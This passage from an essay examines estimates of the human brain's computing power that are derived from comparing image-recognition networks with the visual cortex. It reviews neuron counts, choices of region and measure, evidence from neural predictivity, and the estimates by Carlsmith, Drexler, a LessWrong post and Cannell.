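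The paper's abstract reports approximately 675 million neurons in chimpanzee V1. Carlsmith took this as the total for both hemispheres, but it is the number in one, so this chimpanzee had about 1.35 billion V1 neurons. That agrees well with Collins and colleagues (2016), who found 737 million in one hemisphere of a chimpanzee, or nearly 1.5 billion in both. Carlsmith's misreading made the two studies appear to differ by a factor of two. He then doubled both totals, because the human cortex has about twice as many neurons as the chimpanzee's, and arrived at 1 to 3 billion for human V1. Read correctly, both studies lead to nearly 3 billion. For his calculation he kept the 1995 figure as the lower limit, so his range was 300 million to 3 billion, or 0.3 to 3% of the brain's neurons.

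The doubling is the weak step because it assumes that V1 grew as much as the rest of the cortex. Human V1 also has a lower density of neurons, about 79,000 per cubic millimetre in one count, compared with the 127,000 to 146,000 that Miller and colleagues found in the chimpanzee. At the human density, 1.4 billion neurons would fill 18 cubic centimetres in each hemisphere, more than three times the 4.8 to 5.3 they measured in the chimpanzee. The 1995 figure of 140 million neurons looks too low, because they would fill only 1.8 cubic centimetres, about a third of the chimpanzee's V1, in a much larger brain.

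Anatomists generally agree that V1 expanded much less than the rest of the cortex during human evolution. If human V1 has between one and two times the chimpanzee's volume, it contains about 0.8 to 1.6 billion neurons, or 1 to 2% of the brain's total. Carlsmith's high scenario, which uses 1% of V1 and a multiplier of 1,000, would then give about 5 × 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP/s, much narrower than his range of 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17.

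The density could still be wrong, since published figures for human V1 vary widely. For chimpanzees, another team found 209,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, about 50% more than Miller and colleagues, who attribute the difference to how each team prepared and sampled the tissue. But an error of that size would matter much less than the tenfold uncertainty Carlsmith started with.

### Where the visual cortex ends

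Carlsmith estimated that the whole visual cortex has 1 to 10 billion neurons, but the lower limit looks too low. Carlsmith cites a count by Collins and colleagues of about 400 million neurons in V2, the area next to V1, in one hemisphere of a chimpanzee's brain. Even if human V2 has no more neurons than that, V1 and V2 together have at least 1.6 billion, without counting V3, V4, V5 and the inferior temporal cortex.

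The upper limit is more than half of the roughly 16 billion neurons in the human cortex. Carlsmith thought this seemed high from pictures of the brain, but he kept it for several reasons. Primates pack neurons unusually densely in their visual areas. In the chimpanzee, V1 is 1.2 times as dense as V2, 2.1 times as dense as the area for touch and 3.3 times as dense as the motor cortex. His extrapolation from chimpanzees also gave numbers in this range. Konrad Kording had cited diagrams by the neuroscientist David Van Essen and told him that the human brain dedicates roughly half of its hardware to vision.

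Kording's estimate of half the cortex probably includes every area involved in vision in some way, a much broader definition than V1 to V5 and the inferior temporal cortex. In addition, Van Essen's best-known diagrams are of the macaque, which uses a larger share of its cortex for vision than humans do. Half of the cortex, or about 8 billion neurons, is therefore better treated as an upper limit. A quarter is a reasonable middle value and matches Drexler's figure of 20% of the brain by volume, which is about a quarter of the cortex.

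The table gives the whole-brain figure for each boundary, with neurons as the measure and the matched fraction held at 1%.

| Region | Neurons | Share of the brain's neurons | Whole-brain figure (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.8–1.6 billion | 1–2% | 5 × 10^15 – 10^16 |
| V1 and V2 | 1.6–3.2 billion | 2–4% | 3 × 10^15 – 5 × 10^15 |
| A quarter of the cortex | 4 billion | 5% | 2 × 10^15 |
| Half of the cortex | 8 billion | 9% | 10^15 |

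The ventral stream is the closest match for a network that names objects. It excludes V5, which mainly handles motion, and the rest of the dorsal stream. Nobody seems to have published a neuron count for exactly the ventral areas, but it should fall between the count for V1 and V2 combined and a quarter of the cortex's total.

The choice of boundary matters less than it appears to from the table. If a particular set of neurons recognises objects, drawing a wider boundary around them raises s and lowers the matched fraction by the same factor, so W stays the same. The figures in the table differ because the matched fraction stays at 1% for every region, so the number of neurons assumed to do the network's job rises from 8–16 million in V1 to 80 million in half of the cortex.

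The number of neurons in the cortex is uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024), a review, gives the usual figures of 86 billion neurons in the brain and 16 billion in the cortex, but also lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion for the cortex. Within each study, the people with the most cortical neurons had about twice as many as those with the fewest. If the visual cortex has a quarter of the cortex's neurons, averages of 10 to 21 billion mean it has 2.5 to 5 billion, or 3 to 6% of the neurons in the brain.

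### Neurons, mass, synapses and energy

Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. About 50 billion of them are granule cells, tiny cells with only four or five short dendrites, the branches that receive signals. Counting neurons gives each of these cells the same weight as a cortical neuron with thousands of synapses.

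Carlsmith suggested that some measures might give the visual cortex a larger share of the brain, and these measures differ greatly in how they count the cerebellum. In the figures he cites, the cerebellum weighs 154 grams, or 10% of the brain's mass, and the cerebral cortex, with the white matter beneath it, weighs 1,233 grams, or 82%.

Carlsmith did not estimate how many synapses the cerebellum has, but figures in his notes allow a rough estimate. The cerebellum has up to 15 million Purkinje cells, its large output neurons. If each has 175,000 synapses, as an old study found in rats, together they have up to about 2.6 trillion. Granule cells add another 4 to 5 trillion if each has 80 to 100 synapses, a figure Carlsmith could not trace to its source. Some synapses may be counted in both totals, so the cerebellum probably has fewer than 8 trillion. Two studies estimated that the human neocortex,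 which is nearly all of the cortex, has 150 and 164 trillion. By these estimates, the cortex has about 95% of the synapses in the two structures combined.

Energy use leads to a similar estimate. The cerebral cortex uses 33 to 50 micromoles of ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells, per gram per minute, while the cerebellar cortex uses about 20. Since the cerebral cortex is also eight times as heavy, it must use most of the brain's energy. A fair guess is about 85%, allowing for white matter, which uses less energy than grey matter.

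The table applies each measure to the same region, a visual cortex that makes up a quarter of the cortex. The last row leaves out the rest of the brain, so strictly its result covers only the cortex.

| Measure | Cortex's share of the brain | Visual cortex's share (s) | Whole-brain figure (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 19% | 5% | 2 × 10^15 |
| Mass, as a stand-in for volume | 82% | 20% | 5 × 10^14 |
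| Energy | about 85% | 21% | 5 × 10^14 |
| Synapses | about 95% | 24% | 4 × 10^14 |
| Cortical area | 100% | 25% | 4 × 10^14 |

Counting neurons gives a figure four to five times as high as any of the other four measures, which all give almost the same result. Choosing a measure therefore mainly means deciding whether to count each of the cerebellum's small neurons as equal to a neuron elsewhere in the brain.

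Synapses are probably the best measure for this purpose, because a network's computation grows with its number of connections, and synapses are the brain's closest equivalent. The brain uses much of its energy for signalling, so energy use comes closest to measuring the neural activity that Drexler wanted to compare. Using either measure instead of neurons would cut the estimate in Carlsmith's middle scenario by a factor of four or five, if the boundary of the visual cortex stayed the same.

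One could still count neurons but leave out the cerebellum, as Dario Amodei suggested considering for some tasks. The visual cortex has about a quarter of the remaining neurons, so W would be about 4 × 10^14. But the result would no longer cover the whole brain, and the cerebellum does more than coordinate movement. Carlsmith looked at cases of people born without a cerebellum. Some reports describe normal mental abilities, though other researchers dispute them. Both patients in one study had cognitive impairment, severe in a man of 61 and mild in a woman of 26. A machine that matched everything except the cerebellum might therefore fall short of a person on some mental tasks as well as physical ones.

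V1 is an exception to the general pattern because its neurons are so tightly packed. The whole brain averages about 57,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, and human V1 has about 79,000. V1's share by neurons is therefore about 1.4 times its share by volume, if the volume excludes the white matter beneath it. However, across 25 primate species, including humans, V1 and the inferior temporal cortex have about the same number of synapses per cubic millimetre, so a V1 neuron has fewer synapses than most cortical neurons. In the chimpanzee, V1 covers 10% of the cortical surface but has 20% of the cortical neurons. An estimate that compares the network with V1 alone can therefore change by a factor of about two depending on whether it measures V1's share by surface area or by neurons, even if it ignores the cerebellum.

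### The macaque's visual cortex

We can check these numbers against macaques. Cadieu and colleagues report that people and macaques both recognise objects accurately when they see a picture for less than a tenth of a second, though macaques have far smaller brains. A rhesus macaque has about 6.4 billion neurons, with about 1.7 billion in the cortex, and around half of its cortex is visual. Neurons are packed more densely in the visual areas than in the rest of the cortex, so these areas probably contain about 1 billion neurons, or 16% of the brain's neurons.

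With the same network, image rate, multiplier and matched fraction, the formula gives 10^14 ÷ 0.16, or about 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the macaque's whole brain. A human brain has about 13 times as many neurons, and scaling up by that factor gives 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The calculation that starts from a human visual cortex of 4 billion neurons gives 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

The macaque's total number of neurons doesn't affect the scaled result. A larger total would lower the visual cortex's share and raise the macaque's figure, but it would reduce the scaling factor by the same proportion. The two estimates differ by a factor of four because the human visual cortex has 4 billion neurons and the macaque's has 1 billion. Both calculations assume that 1% of the visual cortex does the same task as the network, which means 40 million neurons in people and 10 million in macaques.

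At least one of the inputs must therefore differ between the species. If both use the same number of neurons for the task, 1% cannot be the right fraction for both. If it is right for macaques, the fraction for people is 0.25%, and the human-based figure rises to 9 × 10^15. If it is right for people, the fraction for macaques is 4%, and the figure scaled up from the macaque falls from 9 × 10^15 to about 2 × 10^15. The multiplier may differ as well. Cadieu and colleagues used seven categories, such as cars, chairs and faces, and macaques cannot name dog breeds as people can. If people's extra neurons let them make finer distinctions, a network would need less computation to match a macaque than to match a person.

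Scaling by number of neurons may also give too low a figure. Neurons are almost three times as densely packed in macaque V1 as in human V1. Densely packed neurons tend to be smaller and receive fewer inputs, so a human neuron may compute more than a macaque one.

The comparison shows that the share and the matched fraction should come from the same species, but not which species gives the better estimate. Much of the evidence on how closely networks resemble the visual cortex, including the recordings by Cadieu and colleagues, comes from macaques. Using that evidence to set the matched fraction and then dividing by the human visual cortex's share could easily make the estimate wrong by a factor of four.

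## How much of the visual cortex's work the network does

The matched fraction, a, is the share of the visual cortex's capacity used for the task the network does. Drexler assumed 1% of the visual cortex. Carlsmith used 10% of the visual cortex, 1% of it, and 1% of V1, which he treated as 0.3% of the visual cortex. His largest and smallest values therefore differ by a factor of about 30, and so do the resulting values of W. Nobody can measure a directly. Measurements of how well a network's internal values predict the firing of neurons suggest that a is not tiny, but the visual cortex also does many tasks that the network doesn't, which suggests that a is well below 1.

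### Predicting neurons from a network

To compare a network with neurons, researchers show both the same pictures. For each picture, an electrode gives one number, the neuron's firing rate, while a layer of the network gives a list of numbers, often thousands. Researchers don't expect a particular unit to match a particular neuron, so they fit a linear map. This is a set of weights, one for each unit, chosen so that the weighted sum of the units comes as close as possible to the neuron's firing rate. They then use those weights to predict the neuron's response to pictures they had held back. Cadieu and colleagues fitted the weights on 80% of their 1,960 pictures, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this for ten different splits.

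A neuron responds a little differently each time the same picture is shown, and a model given only the picture cannot predict those differences. Researchers therefore show each picture repeatedly and work out how much of the variation in firing depends on the picture. This is the explainable variance, and a model's score is the share of it that the model predicts.

Image-recognition networks predict about half of the explainable variance in several visual areas. Daniel Yamins and colleagues (2014), whose results Carlsmith cites, used a network trained to categorise objects. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in macaque IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier models, and the layer below it predicted 51.7% in V4. Cadieu and colleagues tested the same network and two others on their own IT recordings. The other two scored higher, but none of the three captured all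 the explainable variance. The main result for V1 comes from Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*. A network trained to classify images predicted 51.6% of the explainable variance, and a three-layer network that they trained directly on the recordings predicted 49.8%, both higher than the previous best.

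The order of the layers also roughly matches the order of the visual areas. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports that the first half of a classification network's layers predicts V4 better than the second half does, while the second half predicts IT better. In Inception's first layer, 44% of the units are Gabor filters, a kind of edge detector that researchers have long used to describe V1 neurons.

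The most persuasive result is an experiment by Bashivan and colleagues (2019), which Carlsmith describes in his notes. They used a network to design images that would make chosen sites in V4 fire strongly. When monkeys saw the images, those sites fired more than they do for natural pictures. It's much harder to get this kind of control by coincidence than to get a good fit to the responses to one collection of pictures.

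### What a good fit leaves open

The networks' agreement with IT depends heavily on the linear map. Cadieu and colleagues compared which objects the networks represented as similar with which objects IT represented as similar. After they fitted a linear map to the IT recordings, the two higher-scoring networks agreed with IT about as closely as one half of the IT sites agreed with the other half. Without the map, the networks fell short of that level by more than noise could explain.

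Training on object recognition accounts for only part of a network's match with the visual cortex. Storrs and colleagues (2020), also cited in Carlsmith's notes, compared networks with brain scans of human IT. Trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones, so an untrained network, whose weights are random, scored nearly two thirds as high as a trained one. Fitting the map improved the match by 124%. The score therefore reflects the network's design and the fitting as well as its training on object recognition.

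Researchers disagree about whether the fitting is fair, and Open Philanthropy's notes of its conversation with Kate Storrs set out both views. Some neuroscientists think that a good model of the visual system should learn the features that neurons detect, in the right proportions, without any refitting. Others reply that which feature a given neuron prefers is fairly arbitrary, and that one person's neurons don't correspond one-to-one with another's, so the network only needs to contain a set of features from which the neuron's response can be assembled. The second view seems right for estimating a, because the amount of computation needed to produce a set of features shouldn't depend much on how the brain divides them among cells.

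A network can also predict neurons well without doing object recognition. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* describes a model that learned, without labels, to predict the next moment of its input from the recent past. It predicted V1's responses to films of natural scenes as well as, or better than, networks trained to recognise images. A recognition network's success at predicting V1 is therefore weak evidence that V1 does anything specific to naming objects, since edges and textures are useful for almost any visual task. V4's work may be closer to object recognition. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compares networks trained on many tasks and concludes that V4 leans towards tasks about what things are. The same networks predicted V1 better than V4, though, so the area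 whose work looks more like the classifier's is also harder to predict.

Konrad Kording told Open Philanthropy that simple models can describe 30% of the variance in V1's activity, but that you could describe half of the variance in your computer's transistors by realising that the computer is off at night. That would predict the transistors quite well without doing any of the computer's work. The recordings contain nothing as crude as night and day, but simple properties of a picture, such as its contrast, could similarly help a network predict neural activity without doing the cortex's work.

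The scores also depend on how researchers fit and correct them. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* gives noise-corrected correlations of 0.95 for V4 and 0.88 for IT. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, so these correspond to about 90% and 77%, far above the figures from Yamins and colleagues. The standard deviation for V4 is 0.30, which implies that some corrected values are above 1, the maximum for a real correlation, so the noise correction must sometimes overshoot. In 2018, the best network on a separate set of tests called Brain-Score had a correlation of 0.604 for IT, where the recordings' own consistency set a ceiling of 0.817. Dividing by that ceiling and squaring gives roughly 55%. The estimates for IT therefore run from about a half to three quarters of the variance, and part of the difference comes from procedure.

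### From V1 recordings to "at least 7%"

Carlsmith did not base his values of a on these scores, but he thought they might provide an anchor, and worked one out for V1 in a note. It takes the data from Cadena and colleagues and multiplies three numbers:

1. **Half the neurons count.** The team recorded 307 V1 neurons and kept the 166 in which the picture could explain at least 15% of the variance. That is 54%, which Carlsmith rounds to a half. He assumes that pictures explain nothing in the rest.
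2. **In those neurons, pictures explain about 28% of the variance.** The average was 28.5%. The other 71.5% changed from one showing of a picture to the next.
3. **The network predicts about half of that.** The measured share was 51.6%.

Multiplying 0.5 by 0.28 and 0.5 gives 7%. Without the rounding, the result is 8%.

The estimate is "at least" 7% because it counts the discarded neurons as zero. Each of them had less than 15% explainable variance, so if the network predicted about half of that, they would add at most 3.6 percentage points and bring the total to between 11 and 12%. The true figure could still be below 7%, because the estimate assumes that the recorded neurons are typical. Carlsmith adapted the method from Olshausen and Field (2005), who supposed that researchers had characterised only about 40% of V1's neurons. They estimated that models explained 30 to 40% of the variance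 in those neurons, and concluded that science could account for 12 to 16% of what V1 does. If the recordings by Cadena and colleagues also represent only 40% of V1, and the network predicts nothing in the rest, Carlsmith's 7% falls to about 3%.

The rule of thumb that half the neurons respond reliably holds up elsewhere. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* describes recordings from 29,608 V1 neurons in six mice, made with a microscope that detects neural activity as light. The researchers kept the 14,504 neurons (49%) that responded reliably enough. Storrs mentioned that 20 to 30% of V1 neurons don't appear to respond to vision at all.

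Variance explained is a poor substitute for a share of computing capacity, so the 7% can't simply be used as *a* in the formula. The first problem is the variance that doesn't repeat when the same image is shown again. If it is noise, it shouldn't count as capacity, and *a* for V1 would be closer to a half. If it reflects other signals, such as the animal's movements, V1 is also doing other computations and the lower figure is more accurate. *High precision coding in visual cortex* (Stringer, Michaelos et al., 2021) found evidence that much of this variance averages out across neurons. Individual neurons in mouse V1 were unreliable, but the combined activity of up to 50,000 could distinguish edges whose orientations differed by only 0.35 degrees, almost a hundred times finer than mice manage in behavioural tests. A neuron with unpredictable responses can therefore still contribute to a very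 precise calculation.

Explained variance also reflects a neuron's output rather than the computation that produced it. A cell might do a great deal of processing in its dendrites but fire only rarely, and most of that processing would not show up in the spike counts. As networks grow, their scores also barely track the number of arithmetic operations they perform.

### Whether bigger networks fit better

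*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) is the best test of how much of the visual cortex's work the network does. Earlier comparisons used networks that other people had trained in different ways, so nobody could separate the effects of size and training. Gokce and Schrimpf trained over 600 networks themselves under controlled conditions. They made dozens of wider, narrower, deeper and shallower versions of standard designs, including ResNets, vision transformers and EfficientNet-B2. They also varied the training set from one image per category up to all of ImageNet, and did the same with EcoSet, a collection of over 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories.

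They scored each network against recordings from 102 neurons in V1 and 103 in V2, and from 88 electrodes in V4 and 168 in IT, using a linear map of the kind described above. A fifth score, for behaviour, measured whether the network confused the same objects as primates do across 240 images. All the scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best that the noise in the data allows.

The behaviour score kept rising as the networks and training sets grew, and the fitted curve approaches a perfect 1, but very slowly. According to the formula, a score of 0.9 would take around 10^29 FLOPs of training, about ten billion times as many as ResNet-152 used. The match with neurons levelled off. The fitted ceiling for the neural score was 0.43 when the researchers scaled up the total training computation, 0.44 when they scaled up only the size of the network, and 0.48 for ImageNet and 0.50 for EcoSet when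 they scaled up the training set. Different designs ended up with similar scores.

Scale improved the match to behaviour most, followed by IT, V4, V2 and finally V1. ResNets and EfficientNets matched the neurons fairly well even before training, because sliding small filters over a picture resembles what early visual areas do. Training therefore had less to add in V1. But the V1 and V2 tests used only 315 pictures of textures, which may have hidden some differences between networks.

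Gokce and Schrimpf conclude that, for the best match with the brain, extra computation should go mostly into more training images. The number of images should grow as the 0.74 power of the computation, and the size of the network as the 0.26 power. A thousandfold increase in computation would then mean about 170 times as many images and a network about six times as large.

Explained variance can't measure how much arithmetic the brain does, because it came out about the same for two networks in the study whose arithmetic differs by a factor of 28. EfficientNet-B0 needs 0.39 billion multiply-adds per image, and ResNet-152 needs 11 billion. At best, the score shows that a network and the visual cortex have some features in common.

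More recent gains have come mainly from sources other than size:

- Deng, Schwendeman and Guan (2024), in *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex*, won a contest to predict mouse V1 with a model that improved on existing ones by 15 to 30% when predicting the neurons of other mice. They added the positions of objects in the picture and combined several models, which does increase the arithmetic, but by a small multiple.
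- *Self-Attention-Based Contextual Modulation Improves Neural System Identification* describes a change of design. The researchers added self-attention, which lets each part of a picture influence how the network handles the others, to models of 601 macaque V1 neurons.
- *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* goes the other way, using networks with just two layers to model V1 in mice and monkeys.
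- *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* (2026) returns to the idea of predicting the next moment, with a network whose later stages feed back to earlier ones. It matched the response properties of neurons across several visual areas better than the alternatives the researchers tried, including sensitivity to overall motion, which emerged on the way to V5.

The last of these suggests that a network can resemble the visual cortex more closely by doing a task other than classifying still photographs.

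### What else the visual cortex does

The functional method works best if each piece of the brain has one job. Kording told Open Philanthropy that this traditional view, in which V1 detects edges and V4 picks out colours and curves, is dying. Researchers who look for a signal that matters to an animal find it everywhere in the brain. He agreed that there is some specialisation, since sound explains more of the activity in auditory cortex than in visual cortex. Markus Meister, who studies the retina, also said that the brain's regions are heavily interconnected.

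Experiments on mice suggest that V1 handles more than visual information. In 2018, Stringer's group showed mice ImageNet pictures while the animals moved spontaneously. Both the pictures and the movements affected activity in V1, and the same neurons carried both signals in different mixtures. Saleem and colleagues (2017) had mice run along a virtual corridor with identical landmarks in two places. Purely visual neurons should have responded equally to both places, but most V1 neurons responded more strongly, or only, to one, which means that V1 also receives information about where the animal is.

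Human V1 also fills in things the eye never saw. Chong and colleagues (2016) showed people a striped pattern that seemed to rotate because it flashed first in one orientation and then in another. In brain scans, the researchers found a representation of the intermediate orientation, which was never shown, in the part of V1 that corresponds to the path of the apparent movement. Won Mok Shim, another neuroscientist Carlsmith interviewed, described a theory that would explain this, in which V1 receives predictions from later areas, compares them with the signal from the eyes and passes on the difference. She said the evidence for it was not completely clear.

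V1 neurons also do things that an image classifier doesn't. Many respond to the direction of movement, and V1 combines signals from the two eyes, whereas a classifier receives one still image. The visual cortex also keeps learning through changes in the connections between its neurons, whereas a classifier's weights stay fixed once training ends.

The network and the visual cortex may differ most in the tasks they perform. Storrs called naming the main object in a picture "a tiny portion" of what the visual system does. She said people see a three-dimensional space they can move through, full of objects with orientations, materials and possible uses, and she guessed that recognition happens only on top of that description. Kording said that someone looking at a water bottle also wants to know whether they can grasp it and hold it in a particular place, and that other parts of the brain rely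 on the visual system for a vast number of judgments like this. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist, thought it wasn't obvious that object detection is the right description of the visual cortex's task. The visual cortex might be predicting future inputs and rewards, or building a model of how the world changes. He said we don't know how complicated the task is, so any estimate based on comparing the visual cortex with current networks is highly uncertain.

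Researchers also don't have a complete list of what the visual cortex does. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* (2026) describes a circular problem in studying later visual areas. To find out what an area responds to, researchers have to show it the right pictures, but they can't choose them until they know what the area responds to. They have found regions that prefer faces, places, bodies, tools and words, but the properties of large parts of sensory cortex are still unknown.

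All this makes it very unlikely that a is close to 1, but it doesn't show that a is tiny. Some of the extra signals are probably part of recognition rather than a separate job. Predictions from later areas, for example, help people recognise partly hidden objects. Other signals may need little computing. A signal for whether the animal is running carries very little information, even if it reaches thousands of neurons. Kording himself thought that people can already solve much of vision, including detecting objects and dividing up scenes, with "very modest compute".

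### What fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?

If each neuron mixes several signals, no set of cells does only the network's job, so a cannot be defined as a volume of tissue. Carlsmith considered two other definitions. One is the share of spikes or signalling energy that the task drives, which is close to Drexler's immediate neural activity. The other is how many fewer neurons the region would need if evolution rebuilt it to do everything except this task. Both are clear enough in principle, but nobody knows how to work out either one.

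Carlsmith's deepest worry is that the question has no answer. He compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. He doubts that it makes sense to give any fraction, even to say "at least a millionth". A wheelbarrow holds up a load, as legs do, but it supplies no power, can't climb a bank and needs someone to push it, and adding more wheelbarrows doesn't change that. If image classifiers are related to the visual cortex in the same way, choosing a very small value of a doesn't make the estimate cautious. The resulting W isn't an upper limit, because it comes from dividing by a meaningless number.

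The objection is right about tissue, because even a tiny value of a can't be a safe lower limit on a share of the visual cortex if no such share exists. Carlsmith stopped at 1% of V1 because scanners and electrodes can detect the resemblance, but they detect a share of the measurable signal, which need not be a share of the work, as the 7% calculation shows.

The calculation doesn't depend on the anatomical reading of a, because a machine that runs a classifier can also track motion or judge distances, given the right software. We can instead define a as the share of computation that a machine doing everything the visual cortex does would spend on recognising objects as well as a person. This share is well defined if the visual cortex's job can be specified. The factor 1/a then allows for all the other jobs. If a is 10%, everything the visual cortex does would take ten times as much computation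 as human-level recognition, and if a is 1%, it would take a hundred times as much.

In Carlsmith's middle scenario, human-level recognition takes 10^12 FLOP/s and the whole visual cortex is allowed 10^14. That is enough to run about thirty copies of the detector EfficientDet-D7, which needs 3.25 × 10^12 FLOP/s at five images a second, counting each multiply-add as two FLOPs. It's also enough for a hundred separate networks, each as large as the one for recognition and each doing a different job. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4* gives some idea of how much computation such jobs take. Its networks learned tasks that included finding edges, locating vanishing points and solving jigsaws, and they shared one design, so they needed roughly the same arithmetic per image whatever the task. The jobs in a brain probably also share their early stages, which would reduce the total. Learning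 from an image in a training step usually takes only about three times as much arithmetic as classifying it.

On this reading, 1% looks like a fair central value, and perhaps a generous allowance. Whether 10% is plausible depends on the multiplier used with it. In Carlsmith's low scenario, the whole visual cortex gets 10^12 FLOP/s, less than a third of what D7 needs at five images a second. That seems too little for a system that also handles motion and depth. A value of 0.1% would mean that the rest of vision takes about a thousand times as much computation as recognition. That is hard to believe of the tasks on Storrs's list that engineers already know how to do, such as estimating depth. It's easier to believe of the task Marblestone suggested, predicting future inputs and rewards, because nobody knows how detailed the visual cortex's predictions are.

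The drawback of this reading is that it no longer uses any evidence from neurons to set a. It relies on guesses about how much computing power machines would need for certain tasks, some of which no machine yet does as well as a person. A very small a then guards only against the possibility that those tasks need a lot of computing power, and only up to the size of the allowance. It doesn't guard against the possibility that the visual cortex does something nobody has thought to include.

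### Why object recognition and not arithmetic

A task's share of the brain's effort, even if well defined, is useful for this estimate only if effort is related to computation. Mental arithmetic shows how the method can fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone takes 100 seconds to multiply two 32-bit numbers and uses a tenth of their brain to do it. A computer needs one FLOP for this, or 0.01 FLOP/s at the same speed. Dividing by a tenth gives an absurdly low whole-brain figure of 0.1 FLOP/s. Carlsmith similarly doubts that the neural resources people use for noughts and crosses, draughts, chess and Go have any simple relation to the FLOP/s that machines have needed to match human play.

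Carlsmith, partly after discussion with Drexler, considers vision a fairer test than arithmetic or Go because brains evolved to recognise objects. The same neural effort should therefore match far more FLOPs in vision than in arithmetic. If the visual cortex is still somewhat inefficient, it uses more capacity than the task requires, so a is too large and W is too low as a measure of what the tissue could do at its best.

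This is a good reason to start from vision, but it applies to the job that evolution shaped, and sorting photographs into a thousand categories is only part of that job. Eric Jonas, another of Carlsmith's interviewees, was fairly confident that the visual system does not sort objects into a fixed number of categories. If Storrs is right that people first build a description of the scene and then recognise what is in it, human vision is efficient at building the description, and naming a dog's breed is a small addition at the end. Judging a network by its labels would then overstate how much of the visual cortex's work it does if it reaches them by a shortcut. Such shortcuts may be one reason why networks that only learn to name objects have been fragile on unfamiliar pictures.

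Yamins and DiCarlo (2016) proposed a hypothesis that would remove the problem. There may be only a few ways of recognising objects across positions and backgrounds that a layered network can learn efficiently. Evolution and training would then have arrived at similar solutions, and a classifier would be doing the same calculation as part of the ventral stream rather than taking a shortcut. Gokce and Schrimpf's results support only part of this hypothesis. As their networks grew, designs that had started far apart converged on similar scores, but their shared representations still differed from the brain's. The networks' answers nevertheless became steadily more like those of primates, so there seems to be more than one way to recognise objects as primates do.

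## How the choice of inputs drives the whole-brain figure

Estimates of the whole brain's computing power based on image networks run from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. They all fit the same formula, so this 30,000-fold spread comes entirely from the inputs. Besides Drexler and Carlsmith, two other writers made such comparisons, using very different inputs. One compared a much larger network with V1, and the other compared the computation used to train a network with the computation a brain does while it grows up.

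### CoAtNet-7 and V1

*Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* is a LessWrong forum post whose author describes it as playing around with rough numbers. The author had been reading about "biological anchors", which are forecasts of AI based on the computation brains use, and reasoned that such forecasts should work if some algorithm already does the job of one brain region. Image recognition seemed to the author to be the best candidate.

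The post puts V1 at 280 million neurons, or 0.3% of the brain's 86 billion. V1 fills 11 cubic centimetres, about 1% of the brain's volume, and uses 0.18 watts. The post compares V1 with CoAtNet-7, a network with 2.5 billion weights that needs 2.6 × 10^12 FLOPs per image and took 2 × 10^23 FLOPs to train. At ten images a second, on hardware that performs 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt, the network would use 13 watts, about seventy times as much as V1.

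Dividing the brain's 86 billion neurons by the 280 million in V1 gives 307, and multiplying that by the network's 2.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s gives 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. In the general formula, k is 1, s is 0.3% and a is 100%, because the calculation treats all of V1 as doing the same task as the network. The author chose V1 alone to be cautious, leaving out processing that current algorithms certainly don't do.

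The post makes the same extrapolation for training and spreads the total over 18 years of life. It gives 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, although the inputs it lists come to about 10^17. The training figure is 13 times the figure for running the network because training CoAtNet-7 took as many FLOPs as running it at ten images a second for about 240 years, which is 13 times 18 years.

V1's share of the brain is uncertain for two reasons. Measured by volume, it is 1% instead of 0.3%, which would reduce the running figure to 2.6 × 10^15. The neuron count of 280 million is also an old estimate, and counts in chimpanzees suggest it is too low. With 0.8 to 1.6 billion neurons in V1, the figure falls to between 1.4 × 10^15 and 2.8 × 10^15. However, if the 2.6 × 10^12 counts multiply-adds, as published figures for image networks usually do, all these results double.

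The author raised more serious objections after collecting the data. The visual cortex does much more than recognise still pictures 512 pixels square. It joins up the blurred fragments that arrive as the eyes move, builds something like a three-dimensional model of the scene, and works out what is happening as the scene changes. No algorithm came close to people at these tasks, so the author concluded that the starting assumption, that an algorithm already does this brain region's job, "doesn't hold up". An attempt to use hearing instead failed because the numbers were harder to find and speech recognition had not matched people in noisy rooms.

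These objections all mean that a is below 100%, so W should be higher. At a = 1%, the same calculation gives 8 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Another objection is that the eye has 120 million rods, while the network's picture has only a quarter of a million pixels. That gap matters less than it seems, because only about a million fibres run from the eye to the brain, and a colour picture of that size has nearly 800,000 values.

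### Cannell's comparison of training with growing up

In 2022, Jacob Cannell compared vision networks with visual cortex, but he mainly compared the computation used for training rather than for running. He proposed that a system's abilities depend mostly on the total computation it has used to learn, which is its operations per second multiplied by its learning time. For a network, this is the computation used in training, and for an animal, it is all the computation its brain does before maturity. He then ranked several networks and animal brains by this total and checked whether their abilities fell in the same order.

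For vision, he used the largest version of CLIP, an OpenAI system that learned from 400 million captioned pictures. He estimated that its training took about 10^21 operations and gave the same figure for an owl monkey's visual cortex. He judged CLIP's ability to be somewhere between that of an owl monkey's visual cortex and that of a person's. His list also includes AlexNet, an image network from 2012 that took 5 × 10^17 operations to train, and a honeybee's brain, which performs about 10^17 before it matures.

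Cannell's total for the owl monkey depends on his estimate that a human brain performs 10^25 operations by the age of 30. An owl monkey has about 1% of the capacity, matures ten times faster and uses about 10% of its brain for vision, so he divided the human figure by 10,000. He based the human figure on the number of synapses. About 2 × 10^14 synapses, each receiving roughly one spike a second, perform around 10^14 operations a second. Cannell treated this as equivalent to perhaps 10^16 FLOP/s on an ordinary network, which also does arithmetic for its inactive connections. Over a billion seconds, or about 30 years, that makes 10^25.

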